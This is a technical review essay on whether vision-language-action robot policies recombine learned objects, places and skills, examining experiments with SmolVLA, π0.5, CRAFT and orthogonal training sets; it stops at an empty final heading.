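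With fully random placement, objects are no longer confined to neighbourhoods. A circle with a 5 cm radius covers 4.5% of the table, so a policy that always moved to the same spot would score about 4.5% on reach. SmolVLA scored 4%, and Emukpere and colleagues describe smooth, confident grasps at seemingly arbitrary places, with an occasional object caught by accident. π0.5 scored 16%, clearly above 4.5%, so it must have located the object in some episodes.

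### Held-out pairings of object and region

The held-out test again uses small jitter, where the movement is easiest, and includes only SmolVLA. Each object appears in three of the five regions during training and in the other two during the test. Training therefore includes every object and every region (complete marginal coverage), but only 15 of the 25 object-region pairs (60% pair coverage).

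| Pairings | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Held out | 0% | 31% | 2% |

The arm had practised reaching into all five regions, although for other objects, so an unfamiliar place can't explain why it stopped reaching the target. Most of the LIBERO tests lacked this control.

SmolVLA combined the instruction with what it saw, at least for familiar pairings. Its reach on the seen pairings was 100%. Each object had three possible regions, so reach would have been about a third if the policy had linked "mug" to one fixed region.

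A policy that went to one of the five objects at random would reach the target in about 20% of episodes on the held-out pairings. Its probability of reaching the target at most twice in 100 episodes would be less than one in ten million. The arm grasped something in 31 episodes but never finished with the right object. If it had chosen at random, the probability of missing the target all 31 times would be about one in a thousand.

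The most likely explanation is that SmolVLA went back to regions where the named object had appeared in training. This is an inference from the published percentages, because Emukpere and colleagues don't report which regions the arm went to. It fits the tests by Zhang and colleagues, in which SmolVLA returned to an object's old position after the object had been moved.

SmolVLA may have stored a separate fact for each familiar pairing, like the network in the four-place example, and the experiment was small enough to make that easy. If exactly three of the objects could also appear in each region, only 12 or 13 arrangements of the five objects were possible in training. With five instructions per arrangement, the policy had at most 65 cases to learn, apart from small shifts in position. Hill and colleagues' agents handled "not" much better after training with 100 objects than with six, so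 five objects may be too few for a network to learn to treat object and place separately. This policy failed to recombine after this training, but training on a larger set of pairings might give a different result.

A physical robot has shown a similar gap with colours. In *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026), a robot trained to put each cube on the plate of the same colour succeeded in 19 of 20 trials when the colours matched and 9 of 60 when they differed.

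### Is choosing the target the main problem?

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies keep their manipulation skill and fail mainly at selecting the instructed object. Their separate scores make it possible to check this. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, write the success of one stage of a task as a product:

$$\Pr(S) = \Pr(B)\,\Pr(S \mid B)$$

$B$ means that the arm gets to the right object, and $S$ means that it completes the stage. Reach serves as a proxy for $B$, so dividing success by reach roughly estimates how well SmolVLA grasps once the arm is in the right place.

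| SmolVLA's task | Reach | Success among episodes that reach |
|---|---|---|
| Small jitter | 100% | 90% |
| Medium jitter, 500 demonstrations | 93% | 40% |
| Large jitter, 1,000 demonstrations | 100% | 41% |
| Small jitter, seen pairings of the held-out test | 100% | 44% |
| Full random, one object on the table | 38% | 39% |
| Full random, five objects, 10,000 demonstrations | 4% | 2 of 4 episodes |

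Nearly all of the drop in success from small to medium jitter comes from failed grasps. SmolVLA still reaches the right object but usually fails to pick it up, which suggests that its grasping skill is not robust. The held-out test shows the same weakness on familiar pairings, where success is 44%, compared with 90% at small jitter, even though the objects and regions are the same. SmolVLA may learn to grasp partly one pairing at a time, but having fewer demonstrations of each pairing could also lower the score.

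When objects are placed fully at random, performance drops because the arm reaches the correct object less often. This could be because it goes to the wrong object or because it can't find any object, and only the first is a failure of selection.

The researchers separated these causes by reducing the number of objects. With a single object there is nothing to select, yet SmolVLA, trained on 10,000 demonstrations, reached it in only 38% of episodes and succeeded in 15%. Emukpere and colleagues emphasise that 15% is much better than the 2% with five objects, and take this as confirmation that selection is the obstacle. But SmolVLA still failed in 85% of the single-object episodes, so selection cannot be the only obstacle.

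The two-object results are harder to explain by poor object selection alone. If SmolVLA kept its single-object ability and picked one of the two objects at random, it would reach the target in 19% of episodes and grasp something in 24%. It did each in only 4%. Adding a second object seems to have stopped it from finding objects at all, and its few grasps look accidental. It grasped something more often with five objects (12%) than with two (4%), as we would expect if a badly aimed arm had more objects to bump into.

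Selection may still matter during training. With one object, the network can predict where the demonstrator will go from the image alone. With several, it must also match the name in the instruction to an object. If it fails to learn that match, it could also fail to learn to aim at objects. Language would then be the cause of the collapse, even though the visible error is that the arm misses every object.

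Evidence from other policies points to both wrong selection and poor execution. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built ReGuide, which brings the gripper into position near the right object and then lets the unchanged policy continue. Success on recombined tasks rose by up to 56.8 points in simulation, so those policies could act correctly once the gripper was in place. However, ReGuide receives the object's position from a separate module, so it corrects failures to locate the target as well as wrong choices. *Labference* (2026) gives a clearer case of wrong selection, in a task where the robot had to add a weight to a balance. π0.5 picked the correct weight in only 20% of episodes, and in one failure it neatly transferred 100 g where 10 g was needed. *From Intention to Execution*, by contrast, reports that VLAs in unfamiliar situations often show coherent intentions but carry them out badly.

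Selection and execution can also interact. Zhang and colleagues moved three objects in LIBERO's Goal scene, and π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 cm but completed only 47.5% of those tasks. Their correction, which weakens the influence of the remembered position, kept the reach rate at 100% and raised success to 85%. The remembered position evidently interfered with the task even when the arm first went to the right object, so a low success rate after a correct reach does not always mean the model lacks skill.

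### The frozen vision encoder

Both policies learned under a restriction that may have made full random placement harder. Emukpere and colleagues trained only the part of π0.5 that generates movements and froze the rest, leaving those weights unchanged. SmolVLA's default settings do much the same. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) points out that freezing limits how far a model can adapt its representations to controlling a robot. Neither policy could adjust its vision encoder, which processes the camera images, to the small objects on this table.

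In *VLM4VLA* (2026), freezing the vision encoder lowered scores for all three models tested. PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0.5 is built, was affected most, with its SimplerEnv score falling from 55 to 13. *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that freezing π0's encoder also significantly reduced the model's progress on industrial tasks with a real robot.

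*MAPS* (2025) reports the opposite for vision, with performance generally improving when the encoder was frozen. But in the same experiments, freezing the language layers reduced success in SimplerEnv to nearly zero, and Emukpere and colleagues had also frozen π0.5's language layers.

Freezing layers may have hurt π0.5 less than these figures suggest, because its starting version had already trained on robot data and, in tests by Zhang and colleagues, could still attend to a named object after it moved. The frozen layers may have contained the object's location, while the trained part never learned to use it. At large jitter, π0.5 succeeded 10% of the time, against 41% for the much smaller SmolVLA. Model size alone can't explain these results, and π0.5's scores here are a poor guide to what it can do with full training.

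Freezing can't fully explain why policies rely on remembered places, either. OpenVLA-OFT and the LIBERO version of π0.5 had the same problem in other studies, and Chen and colleagues found it in a fully trained π0.5. Emukpere and colleagues tested only one movement in one simulator, so their results don't show how a policy would separate selection from execution when the verb changes as well.

### Randomising in training and in testing

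At each of the four placement levels, Emukpere and colleagues drew test positions from the same distribution as training positions. With fully random placement, the named object had no usual place for a policy to memorise, so SmolVLA's 2% at that level is a failure to learn the task. The evidence for memorisation comes from the held-out pairings, where the test breaks an association that was present in training.

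Zhang and colleagues moved objects in the Goal scene to new places, left the old places empty and tested the policies without retraining them. π0.5 reached all targets that had moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30 cm and 24% of those that had moved further. For the same distances, SmolVLA reached 2.5%, 0% and 0%. After retraining with large jitter, SmolVLA reached its target every time, in regions whose corners lie 10 cm from the centre. The scenes differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that moderate variation in training taught SmolVLA to correct its aim, not to look for a familiar object in a new region.

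Varying the training layouts can have a larger effect. Chen and colleagues trained a real robot arm on 400 demonstrations, either all in one layout or spread over four layouts in which the same instruction required different reaches. With one layout, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials at positions that no training layout had used. With four, it succeeded in 30, and in 35 when each training update also paired demonstrations that shared an instruction but came from different layouts. Adding demonstrations without varying the layouts brought no similar gain in LIBERO. Going from a quarter of the original demonstrations to all of them barely changed π0.5's success with swapped objects in three suites and lowered it from 40% to 24% in the Object suite.

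One of their failed attempts shows why random placement can also make a remembered movement unreliable without giving the policy a usable alternative. They mirrored the Object scenes from front to back and added the matching demonstrations. The same instruction now required a different movement, but the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, so the policy could not tell well enough which movement to make. Success on the unaltered tasks fell from 94% to 24%. It recovered to 97% when they also shifted the mirrored scenes, which made the difference clear in the camera image.

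## Which combinations training has to include

Emukpere and colleagues trained SmolVLA on 15 of the 25 pairings of object and region, and it never succeeded on a held-out pairing. Demonstrating all 25 would have avoided this problem, but the number of combinations multiplies with every choice an instruction contains. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked which combinations a robot arm has to practise before it can handle the rest.

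### Choosing an object, a container and a button

In the pick-and-place task, a simulated arm puts any of four objects into any of four containers, which makes 16 combinations. In pick-place-press, it then presses any of four buttons, which makes 64.

The policy is a transformer trained from scratch to imitate demonstrations from a motion planner. A frozen vision network processes the images. The policy receives its instruction as one code for each choice (object 2, container 3, button 1) rather than as a sentence, so it doesn't have to work out which word refers to what.

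Every training set had full marginal coverage, but this was not enough when the set was small. The table gives results for pick-place-press. The loss measures how far predicted movements are from demonstrated ones.

| Combinations in training | Loss on training combinations | Loss on new combinations | Success on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0342 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.0066 | 0.0155 | 23.9% |
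| 16 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 82.3% |

The three policies have almost identical loss on the training combinations. Success levelled off once training included around 16 of the 64 combinations, or around 8 of the 16 in pick-and-place. Wang and colleagues kept the total number of demonstrations the same for every training set, so sets with more combinations had fewer demonstrations of each.

### Three sources of the gap

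Wang and colleagues also derived a bound on how much worse a policy can do on the test than in training. Let $l$ be the full instruction, $l_i$ one part of it (such as the container) and $l_{-i}$ the other parts. The situation $z$ consists of the camera images and the arm's state, and $a$ is the action. Training examples follow a distribution $p(z, a, l)$ and test examples follow $q(z, a, l)$. If the loss always lies between 0 and some maximum $M$, the difference $\Delta$ between the average test loss and the average training loss satisfies

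$$|\Delta| \le M\Big(\lVert q(l_i) - p(l_i)\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_{p(l_i)}\lVert q(l_{-i}\mid l_i) - p(l_{-i}\mid l_i)\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_{p(l)}\lVert q(z,a\mid l) - p(z,a\mid l)\rVert_1\Big)$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they don't overlap.

1. The first term compares how often each single choice occurs. It is large if the test uses a container that was rare or absent in training.
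2. The second term compares what each choice is combined with. It is large if object 0 always went into container 0 in training but can go anywhere in the test.
3. The third term compares the situations and actions that follow from the same full instruction. It is large if, for example, the test scenes look different.

The proof changes one factor at a time. The test distribution is a product of three factors, $q(l_i)$, $q(l_{-i}\mid l_i)$ and $q(z,a\mid l)$, or $q_1q_2q_3$ for short, and the training distribution is $p_1p_2p_3$. Adding and subtracting $p_1q_2q_3$ and $p_1p_2q_3$ gives

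$$q_1q_2q_3 - p_1p_2p_3 = (q_1-p_1)\,q_2q_3 + p_1(q_2-p_2)\,q_3 + p_1p_2(q_3-p_3)$$

The unchanged factors sum to 1, so multiplying each piece by the loss, which is at most $M$, and summing over all cases leaves the three distances.

The proof is correct, but the bound is too loose to help anyone choose a training set. Two averages between 0 and $M$ can never differ by more than $M$, and the bound's second term alone can exceed that limit. Suppose $M = 1$ and the test uses all 64 combinations equally often. The second term is 1.875 if training consists of four combinations in which the object, container and button numbers match, and 1.5 if it consists of 16 combinations in which every choice occurs four times. Any other 16 combinations would also give 1.5, so the term doesn't shrink when the 16 cover more pairs.

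Wang and colleagues also interpret the third term too broadly. They use it to describe the unfamiliar situations that new combinations create, such as holding object 0 above container 3, but it averages over training instructions only. If the same planner carries out the same instruction in the same kind of scene, the third term is zero, and the unfamiliar situations enter through the second term. The bound is more useful as a list of things to check than as a calculation.

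### Sixteen combinations that contain every pair

It takes only a simple rule to build a set of 16 combinations with complete pair coverage. Number the objects, containers and buttons from 0 to 3, and let

$$\text{button} = (\text{object} + \text{container}) \bmod 4$$

where "mod 4" means the remainder after division by 4. Object 2 in container 3, for instance, goes with button 1, because 5 leaves a remainder of 1. The full set looks like this, with the button in each cell:

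| | Container 0 | Container 1 | Container 2 | Container 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Object 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Object 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Object 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each pair of object and container has its own cell, so it occurs exactly once. Every button appears once in each row, which covers all pairs of object and button, and once in each column, which covers all pairs of container and button. A smaller set would miss some pairs, since there are 16 pairs of object and container and each combination contains only one. Statisticians call such a design an orthogonal array and use it to plan experiments with many factors.

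Wang and colleagues trained a policy on an orthogonal set of 16 combinations, and it succeeded in 78.2% of trials on the 48 unseen ones. A policy trained on all 64 succeeded in 78.6% of trials overall.

In the orthogonal set, the object and the container together determine the button, so a policy could memorise the button for each of the 16 object-container pairs and ignore the button code. That policy would press the wrong button on every unseen combination, because each one uses a different button from the one its pair had in training. The 78.2% success rate on unseen combinations rules this out as the policy's main strategy.

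Both policies had the same total number of demonstrations, so the one trained on all 64 combinations had a quarter as many for each combination as the one trained on 16. Their near-tie therefore doesn't show that the other 48 combinations are useless. Orthogonal training did better when demonstrations were scarce, and its lead shrank as the total grew.

#### Why pairs might matter

Across many training sets, unseen combinations were easier when more of their pairs had occurred in training, most clearly in sets of up to 12 combinations. A theory of simpler learners may explain this, though the bound doesn't. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) studies kernel models, a type of statistical model that approximates some neural networks. It proves that, on a new input, such a model can only add up values for the single parts and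 partial combinations that occurred in training.

The combination of object 0, container 0 and button 1 is missing from the table above. After orthogonal training, the model has a value for each of its three parts and each of its three pairs, but not for the full triple. After training on the four matching combinations, the model has a value for only one of the three pairs. It has no pair values for 24 of the 60 combinations left out of that smaller set.

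Wang and colleagues expect some longer tasks to need larger groups of choices than pairs. Software testers face a similar problem. According to NIST, the US standards agency, one or two settings cause most software failures, but many appear only when three or more settings have particular values.

In image recognition, too, adding new combinations to the training data helps more than adding images of the same ones. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to name two properties of an image, such as a digit and its colour. When they used four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy was still 60 to 80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. Adding combinations helped, but accuracy on new ones passed 90% on most datasets only when training covered more than three quarters of all pairs. They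 also proved that two combinations per property value would be enough if the network represented each combination as the sum of one vector per property. Their networks came close to that structure only after very varied training. Physical robots may need fewer combinations, since *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024) reports success on 59 of 90 new pairings after varying one factor at a time in training.

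Wang and colleagues also trained a policy on human demonstrations, in a task with 27 combinations of object, container and target station. After training on an orthogonal set of nine, the policy succeeded in 11.7% of trials on those nine and 13.0% on the other 18. A policy that ignored the instruction could reach at most 5.6% on the 18, so this policy used the instruction to some extent. But the similar scores are weak evidence of recombination, because the policy failed in nearly nine in ten trials even on the combinations it was trained on.

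### Skills without steering

A policy can fail on a new combination because it can't perform one of the movements, or because the instruction doesn't trigger the right ones. To separate these causes, Wang and colleagues trained a pick-place-press policy on only the four matching combinations: (0,0,0), (1,1,1), (2,2,2) and (3,3,3). This "diagonal" set contains every object, container and button, but the object code alone determines the container and button. The policy did well on these four combinations and succeeded in 0.4% of trials on the other combinations.

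The researchers then trained it briefly on one demonstration of each of the 64 combinations, and its success rate on the 60 combinations outside the diagonal rose to 54.7%. A policy trained from scratch with the same total number of demonstrations did much worse. One demonstration per combination is very little for learning to grasp, place and press, so the first policy could probably already make these movements and mainly had to learn which code controls each one.

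The added demonstrations include every combination in the test, so the 54.7% shows how much the policy gained from a single example of each, not how well it transfers zero-shot. Fine-tuning on an orthogonal set of 16 demonstrations gave a similar trend and beat random sets of the same size. That set leaves at least 44 combinations without any demonstration, and success on those alone would be a fairer measure of transfer.

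The added demonstrations may also have taught new movements. The diagonal policy had never carried object 0 to container 3, and the path or the wrist camera's view may differ from anything in its training data. Recording which container and button it chose in failed episodes would test the steering explanation more directly.

#### Steering without new demonstrations

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, avoided this problem by leaving the training data and the weights unchanged. Li built 20 new tasks from grasps and placements in LIBERO. In one, the robot has to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. During training, it had moved the cream cheese only into the bowl, and had moved other objects, such as the bowl, to the cabinet. π0 succeeded in 9% of episodes.

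For each training task, Li averaged the network's internal activity at the words of the instruction over 20 demonstrations. Call the averages for the two source tasks $T_1$ and $T_2$. During a new task, Li changed the activity $h$ at every step to

$$h' = h + (1 - 2\alpha)(T_1 - T_2)$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 over the episode. This pushes the policy towards the first task at the start and towards the second at the end. Success rose to 83%. Simply replacing the first task's instruction with the second's halfway through gave 69%. π0 could therefore already perform both halves of most of these tasks, but the new instruction did not make it combine them.

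With the same switch of instructions, π0-FAST scored 35%, UniVLA 2% and OpenVLA-OFT 0%. These models may lack reusable halves, or they may be unable to start the second half from where the first one ends.

π0's halves were not ways of finding objects, however. In four of the tasks, Li put a new object in an old one's place. The orange juice, for example, stood where the wine bottle had been in training, and the wine bottle stood elsewhere within reach. Steered with the activity and the wording of the wine-bottle task, the arm picked up the orange juice. Success averaged 85% on these four tasks. π0 was recombining remembered reaches, so memorising and recombining are not exclusive. If the layout never changes, success on new pairs of object and destination can't show whether the policy locates either of them.

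### When one choice depends on another

Many robot systems split a long instruction into steps and give the policy one step at a time. Wang and colleagues tested this modular approach using a program that always supplied the correct step. In pick-place-press, the modular policy did well on new combinations even after sparse training. The policy never received the container code while pressing a button, so it couldn't link the two codes, which removes the second term of the bound.

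In a third task, the arm has to put one object into a container and then a second object into a different one. The instruction names both objects but only the second container. The first object can go into any of the other three containers. To keep the named container free, the policy needs information about the second placement while it makes the first.

The modular policy receives only the first object's code at that point, so if all four containers are equally common, it will pick the reserved one about a quarter of the time, however many demonstrations it has had. A policy that received the full instruction made this mistake much less often on new combinations, after training on 16 tasks that covered all 16 pairings of first object and second container. A modular system could avoid the problem only if its planner passed on the restriction, for example as "put the mug anywhere except the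 red box".

Here too, reducing the number of pairings to 12, 9 and 6 while keeping 16 training tasks lowered success on new combinations, and the arm used the reserved container more often. In a smaller version with only four pairings, it also grasped the first object less often. Wang and colleagues suspect that the codes for the two objects had become linked, so the policy could no longer distinguish which one to pick up first.

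Success was low in this task even with familiar instructions. In one set of runs, success was 62% on training combinations and 16% on new ones. Part of the difficulty is that the demonstrations show several correct containers for the same instruction. When the researchers left the container out of the simple pick-and-place instruction, success fell from 71% to 50%, although that task has only one placement.

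These experiments cover a few short tasks, with policies that had no pretraining on language or on other robots. The number 16 also depends on having four options per choice. With ten options, covering every pair would take at least 100 combinations, although that is only a tenth of the 1,000 possible.

### New combinations in pretrained policies

*Same Scene, Different Task* reports the same kind of gap in VLAs. The researchers tested public versions of four policies trained on LIBERO, including Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. They used six pick-and-place tasks from the Goal suite and five new pairings of the same objects and destinations. When a policy completed the wrong task, they recorded which one.

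| Policy | Success on trained pairings | Success on new pairings | Completes a trained task with the same object | Completes a trained task with the same destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.4% | 50.9% | 38.4% | 2.8% |
| π0-FAST | 88.8% | 19.5% | 41.9% | 4.1% |
| π0 | 94.6% | 2.9% | 9.6% | 48.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.1% | 2.0% | 39.3% | 25.5% |

The last two columns cover the new pairings. The policies often followed one half of the instruction and replaced the other with its counterpart from training. In one episode, π0.5 was told to put the wine bottle on the stove but put it on the rack, as it had in training.

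The researchers attribute such failures to a vision shortcut, in which the model follows the image instead of the instruction. This fits π0.5, because once the arm holds the bottle, the image resembles demonstrations that end at the rack. It fits π0 less well. All the tasks start from the same scene, so when π0 goes for the wrong object at the start, it can't have picked the task from the image. The word for the destination probably triggered a stored task, as in the tests where π0 reached for the remembered location of the object named in the instruction.

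#### Borrowing a movement from another demonstration

Their remedy, CRAFT, trains the policy on new instructions without new demonstrations. Suppose a demonstration shows the arm reaching for the blue cube to put it on the blue plate. The method keeps the image and changes the instruction to a combination that nobody demonstrated. There is no recorded movement for that image and instruction together, so CRAFT borrows one:

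1. Two sets of learned tokens summarise the inputs. The "skill" tokens can use the image and the instruction, while the "state" tokens can use only the image. The network that generates movements receives both summaries and nothing else.
2. A vision-language model marks where picking ends and placing begins in each demonstration, so that every frame has a label such as "pick blue cube".
3. Training makes skill summaries interchangeable. A summary from one episode of picking the blue cube should also predict the right movement in another such episode, and a summary from picking the red cube should not.
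4. If the new instruction changes only a later step, such as the plate, the arm should continue as before, and the original movement is the target.
5. If it changes the current step, for example to the green cube, CRAFT combines the new skill summary with the state summary from a demonstration of picking the green cube. The target is the movement in that demonstration.

The researchers tested CRAFT on two simulated tasks. One has four cubes and four plates, and the demonstrations cover only the four same-colour pairings. The other adds a button and uses two colours, and the demonstrations cover two of the eight combinations. The table gives success on the undemonstrated combinations.

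| Method | Two steps: π0.5 | Two steps: π0 | Two steps: GR00T | Three steps: π0.5 | Three steps: π0 | Three steps: GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full training | 8.4% | 2.8% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| One step at a time | 25.7% | 12.7% | 13.1% | 5.8% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Counterfactual action guidance | 66.5% | 6.8% | 4.9% | 21.8% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| CRAFT | 84.2% | 64.3% | 72.1% | 62.6% | 40.7% | 31.9% |

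CRAFT scored at least 94% on the demonstrated combinations in every case. Part of the 66.5% scored by guidance, the method that exaggerates the effect of the words, comes from LoRA, a lighter form of training that adjusts the pretrained model through small added matrices. π0.5 trained with LoRA scored 46.3% without guidance.

Giving the policy one step of the instruction at a time helped far less than it did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Splitting the instruction removes irrelevant words but does not change the image. In training, an arm holding a red cube always moved to the red plate, so the policy can still choose the plate by looking at the cube.

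Training had to include instruction changes to both the current step and later steps. π0.5 reached 84.2% when trained on both, compared with 14.7% when trained only on changes to the current step and 0.4% when trained only on changes to later steps.

CRAFT's altered instructions come from the same undemonstrated combinations as the test. The policy has therefore already trained on many of the test pairings, though never on a demonstration of the whole task, so its scores don't show how it would handle wholly new instructions. The researchers also chose which version of each policy to report by its success on the same test episodes that produced its score. They did this for every method, which keeps the comparison fairly even but probably raises all the scores. Each result comes from a single training run.

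In the simulated task with four colours, the plates never move, and each cube starts in the quarter of the table that holds the plate of its own colour. "Green" therefore always refers to the same quarter, whether it describes a cube or a plate. A policy could remember the four quarters, use its cameras only to aim within them, and still pass. Testing whether it looks for the plate would require moving the plates. Ordinary training may have scored badly partly because no demonstration showed the arm carrying a cube from one quarter to another, though CRAFT's success shows that the same demonstrations can teach a policy to do so.

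When the cube and plate differed in colour, π0.5 succeeded in only 9 of 60 trials on the real robot. CRAFT raised that to 43, with no loss when the colours matched.

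## Physical robots in new homes and with new pairings

The robot arm that succeeded in 9 of 60 trials with mismatched cubes and plates had practised only with matching colours. Robots with far more varied training might not fail this way. Some now learn from recordings made in a hundred homes, and they cope well with new places. It is harder to tell whether they also recombine what they have learned, because the more data a robot has trained on, the harder it is to show that a test is new.

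### A fork, a container and a table

In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) had a robot arm put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. They varied five factors, with four values each: the type of fork, its position, the type of container, the table height and the table surface. Of the 1,024 possible combinations, people demonstrated the task in only 16, ten times each.

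The policy receives a goal state instead of an instruction, and the task never changes, so target selection matters little. The study tests whether a policy that has handled a new fork position and a new table height separately can handle both at once.

Somebody has to raise the table or swap the bowl by hand, so the researchers measured effort by the number of factor changes. They compared several ways to collect the data:

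| Strategy | What changes during data collection |
|---|---|
| No variation | Nothing |
| Single factor | One factor only |
| L | One factor at a time, always starting from the same base set-up |
| Stair | One factor at a time, keeping the earlier changes |
| Diagonal | All factors together, each to a value not used before |
| Random | All factors, drawn at random |
| Complete | Everything, until every combination has occurred |

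They first tested these strategies in simulation, with ten values per factor. When only two factors varied, L, Stair and Diagonal did nearly as well with 20 changes as Complete did with 100. When all five varied, only Stair clearly beat Random.

On the real robot, L and Stair each use 16 combinations that cover 70 of the 160 possible pairs of values, so Stair's advantage can't come from covering more pairs. It may come from covering more varied ones, since every pair in L includes at least one base value. An orthogonal set of 16 would cover all 160 pairs, but each new set-up would require four changes instead of one.

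Gao and colleagues then tested the L policy on 90 new pairings, nine for each pair of factors. The table separates the pairings that involve the fork's position from the rest.

| Training data | Pairings with a new fork position | Other pairings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, plus earlier robot data | 20 of 36 | 39 of 54 | 59 of 90 |
| L only | 1 of 36 | 27 of 54 | 28 of 90 |
| No variation, plus earlier robot data | 7 of 36 | 15 of 54 | 22 of 90 |

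The earlier data come from BridgeData V2, an open collection of robot demonstrations. Without them, the policy almost never handled a new fork position together with another change, but it handled half of the other pairings. In simulation, policies had combined pairs of factors well without any earlier data. BridgeData V2 may have helped because it shows robot arms reaching for many places, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

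Even with the earlier data, the policy succeeded in only 2 of 9 trials when both the fork's position and the table's height were new. Both factors change how the arm must move to grasp the fork, so it needs a grasp that no demonstration in this kitchen shows. Nine trials give only a rough estimate for any one pair of factors, but the difference between 59 and 28 out of 90 is far too large to be due to chance.

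Freezing the vision encoder worked badly here too. On three of the pairs, one policy with a frozen encoder succeeded in 2 of 27 trials, and another with a different frozen encoder succeeded in none. A policy trained from scratch succeeded in 5, and the one that also used earlier robot data succeeded in 15.

The researchers also took the robot to two other kitchens, which had different countertops and lighting. With the earlier data, Stair succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, L in 24 and the no-variation condition in 1. Without the earlier data, L succeeded in 11 and Stair in none. The paper's introduction compares Stair's 77.5% with 27.5% for training without earlier data, but the second figure is L's, and Stair's was 0%.

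The timing of training on the earlier data also mattered. The policy with 31 successes kept training on BridgeData V2 while it learned the fork task. A policy that trained on BridgeData V2 first and then only on the fork demonstrations had 21. This result suggests that a VLA loses some of its generality when developers adapt it using new demonstrations alone, as they often do.

### From three homes to a hundred

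Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *π0.5*, using two-armed wheeled robots to record about 400 hours of household tasks in about 100 homes. These recordings supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest included data from other kinds of robot, and images and text from the web.

The policy chooses its movements in two stages. From the observation $o$ and the overall command $\ell$ ("clean the kitchen"), it first writes a short step $\hat{\ell}$ ("pick up the plate"). It then predicts the movement $a$ from the step:

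$$\pi(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat{\ell})\,\pi(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell)$$

The researchers tested the robot in homes that were not in the training data. It had to put dishes in a sink, put an item in a drawer, put laundry in a basket and make a bed. They awarded points for partial progress, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%. When an expert rather than the model chose the steps, the score was slightly lower, which suggests that choosing steps was not the main obstacle.

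To measure the effect of variety, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version trained on the same number of unique examples, so adding locations increased the variety of the data but not the amount. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations.

A separate test measured how often the robot chose the object named in its instruction. In two unfamiliar kitchens, the robot faced five objects and received an instruction such as "put the scissors in the drawer". The researchers placed the named object further away than the others. A robot that picked at random would choose correctly about 20% of the time, and one that always took the nearest object would never choose correctly. The robot chose the correct object and completed the task more often as the number of training locations grew.

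The robot's performance improved more slowly with kinds of object absent from the training set, such as a funnel and safety goggles. Removing the web data made the robot significantly worse at following instructions about these objects, but did not significantly change its average performance on the four household tasks. The robot seems to have learned some object names from the web and most of its handling skills from robot data.

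### A model that trained in the test homes

If a robot earns 70% of the points in a new home, it may have lost the rest because the home was unfamiliar or because the tasks are difficult. To tell which, Black and colleagues trained another version on data from the test homes. That version could have memorised where the sink was, but the version trained in 104 other locations performed about as well.

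This is a strong control for layout memorisation. The version trained on 104 locations can't have stored the layout of a home that was absent from its data, and the comparison shows that knowing the layout would have added little. Familiarity with the home was not enough by itself, since a version trained on the test homes without the other data sources did significantly worse.

"About as well" has a margin of error, because the standard evaluation had 40 trials per policy. If each trial were a simple pass or fail and both policies passed 80%, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 points. Partial credit probably makes the actual error smaller, but the evaluation could still miss a modest benefit from prior exposure to the home.

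The comparison doesn't test held-out combinations, because the robot had practised all four tasks in other homes. Dishes went into sinks in both training and the test. A policy that had learned "plate" and "sink" only as a pair would lose no points, provided it could find both in the new kitchen. The five-object test has the same limitation. It varies which object the robot must pick up, but cutlery and tools still go in the drawer and dishes in the sink. Telling the robot to put the plate in the laundry basket would test recombination.

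Physical Intelligence acknowledges this limit, saying the model is meant to cope with new settings, not to learn new skills. The home results are also compatible with π0.5's poor scores in simulation, where developers had adapted it to a few layouts or a single table. The same model can look for objects after training in a hundred homes but return to memorised positions after training in one scene.

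### Asking for the opposite

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, came with tests of new tasks as well as new places. In one of them, Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, reversed a habit from the training data. The robot had learned to clear tables by putting rubbish in the rubbish bin and dishes in a tub. They now told it to put the dishes in the rubbish bin and the rubbish in the tub.

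The test uses 12 objects and gives one point for each that ends up in the requested place. A robot that follows its old habit scores 0, while one that puts each object in a random container scores 6 on average. π0.7 did significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6.

This instruction is counterfactual and also tests new object-destination pairings. Uncertainty about what the model has seen matters much less here. Even if some web page describes dishes in a rubbish bin, the robot's own recordings strongly favour putting them elsewhere, so the robot can succeed only by following the instruction despite those recordings.

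In another test, the robot was instructed to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the company had only collected data for the opposite direction. π0.7 needed help from a second model, which generates a picture of how the scene should look after the next step. That model was trained on images and videos from the web as well as robot data. So some of the recombination happened when the second model generated the picture, before the robot policy chose a movement.

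π0.7's training data include recordings of older models during evaluation. Ai and colleagues left out all such recordings from tests of generalisation, because the new model could otherwise have trained on the tasks used to test it.

### The air fryer

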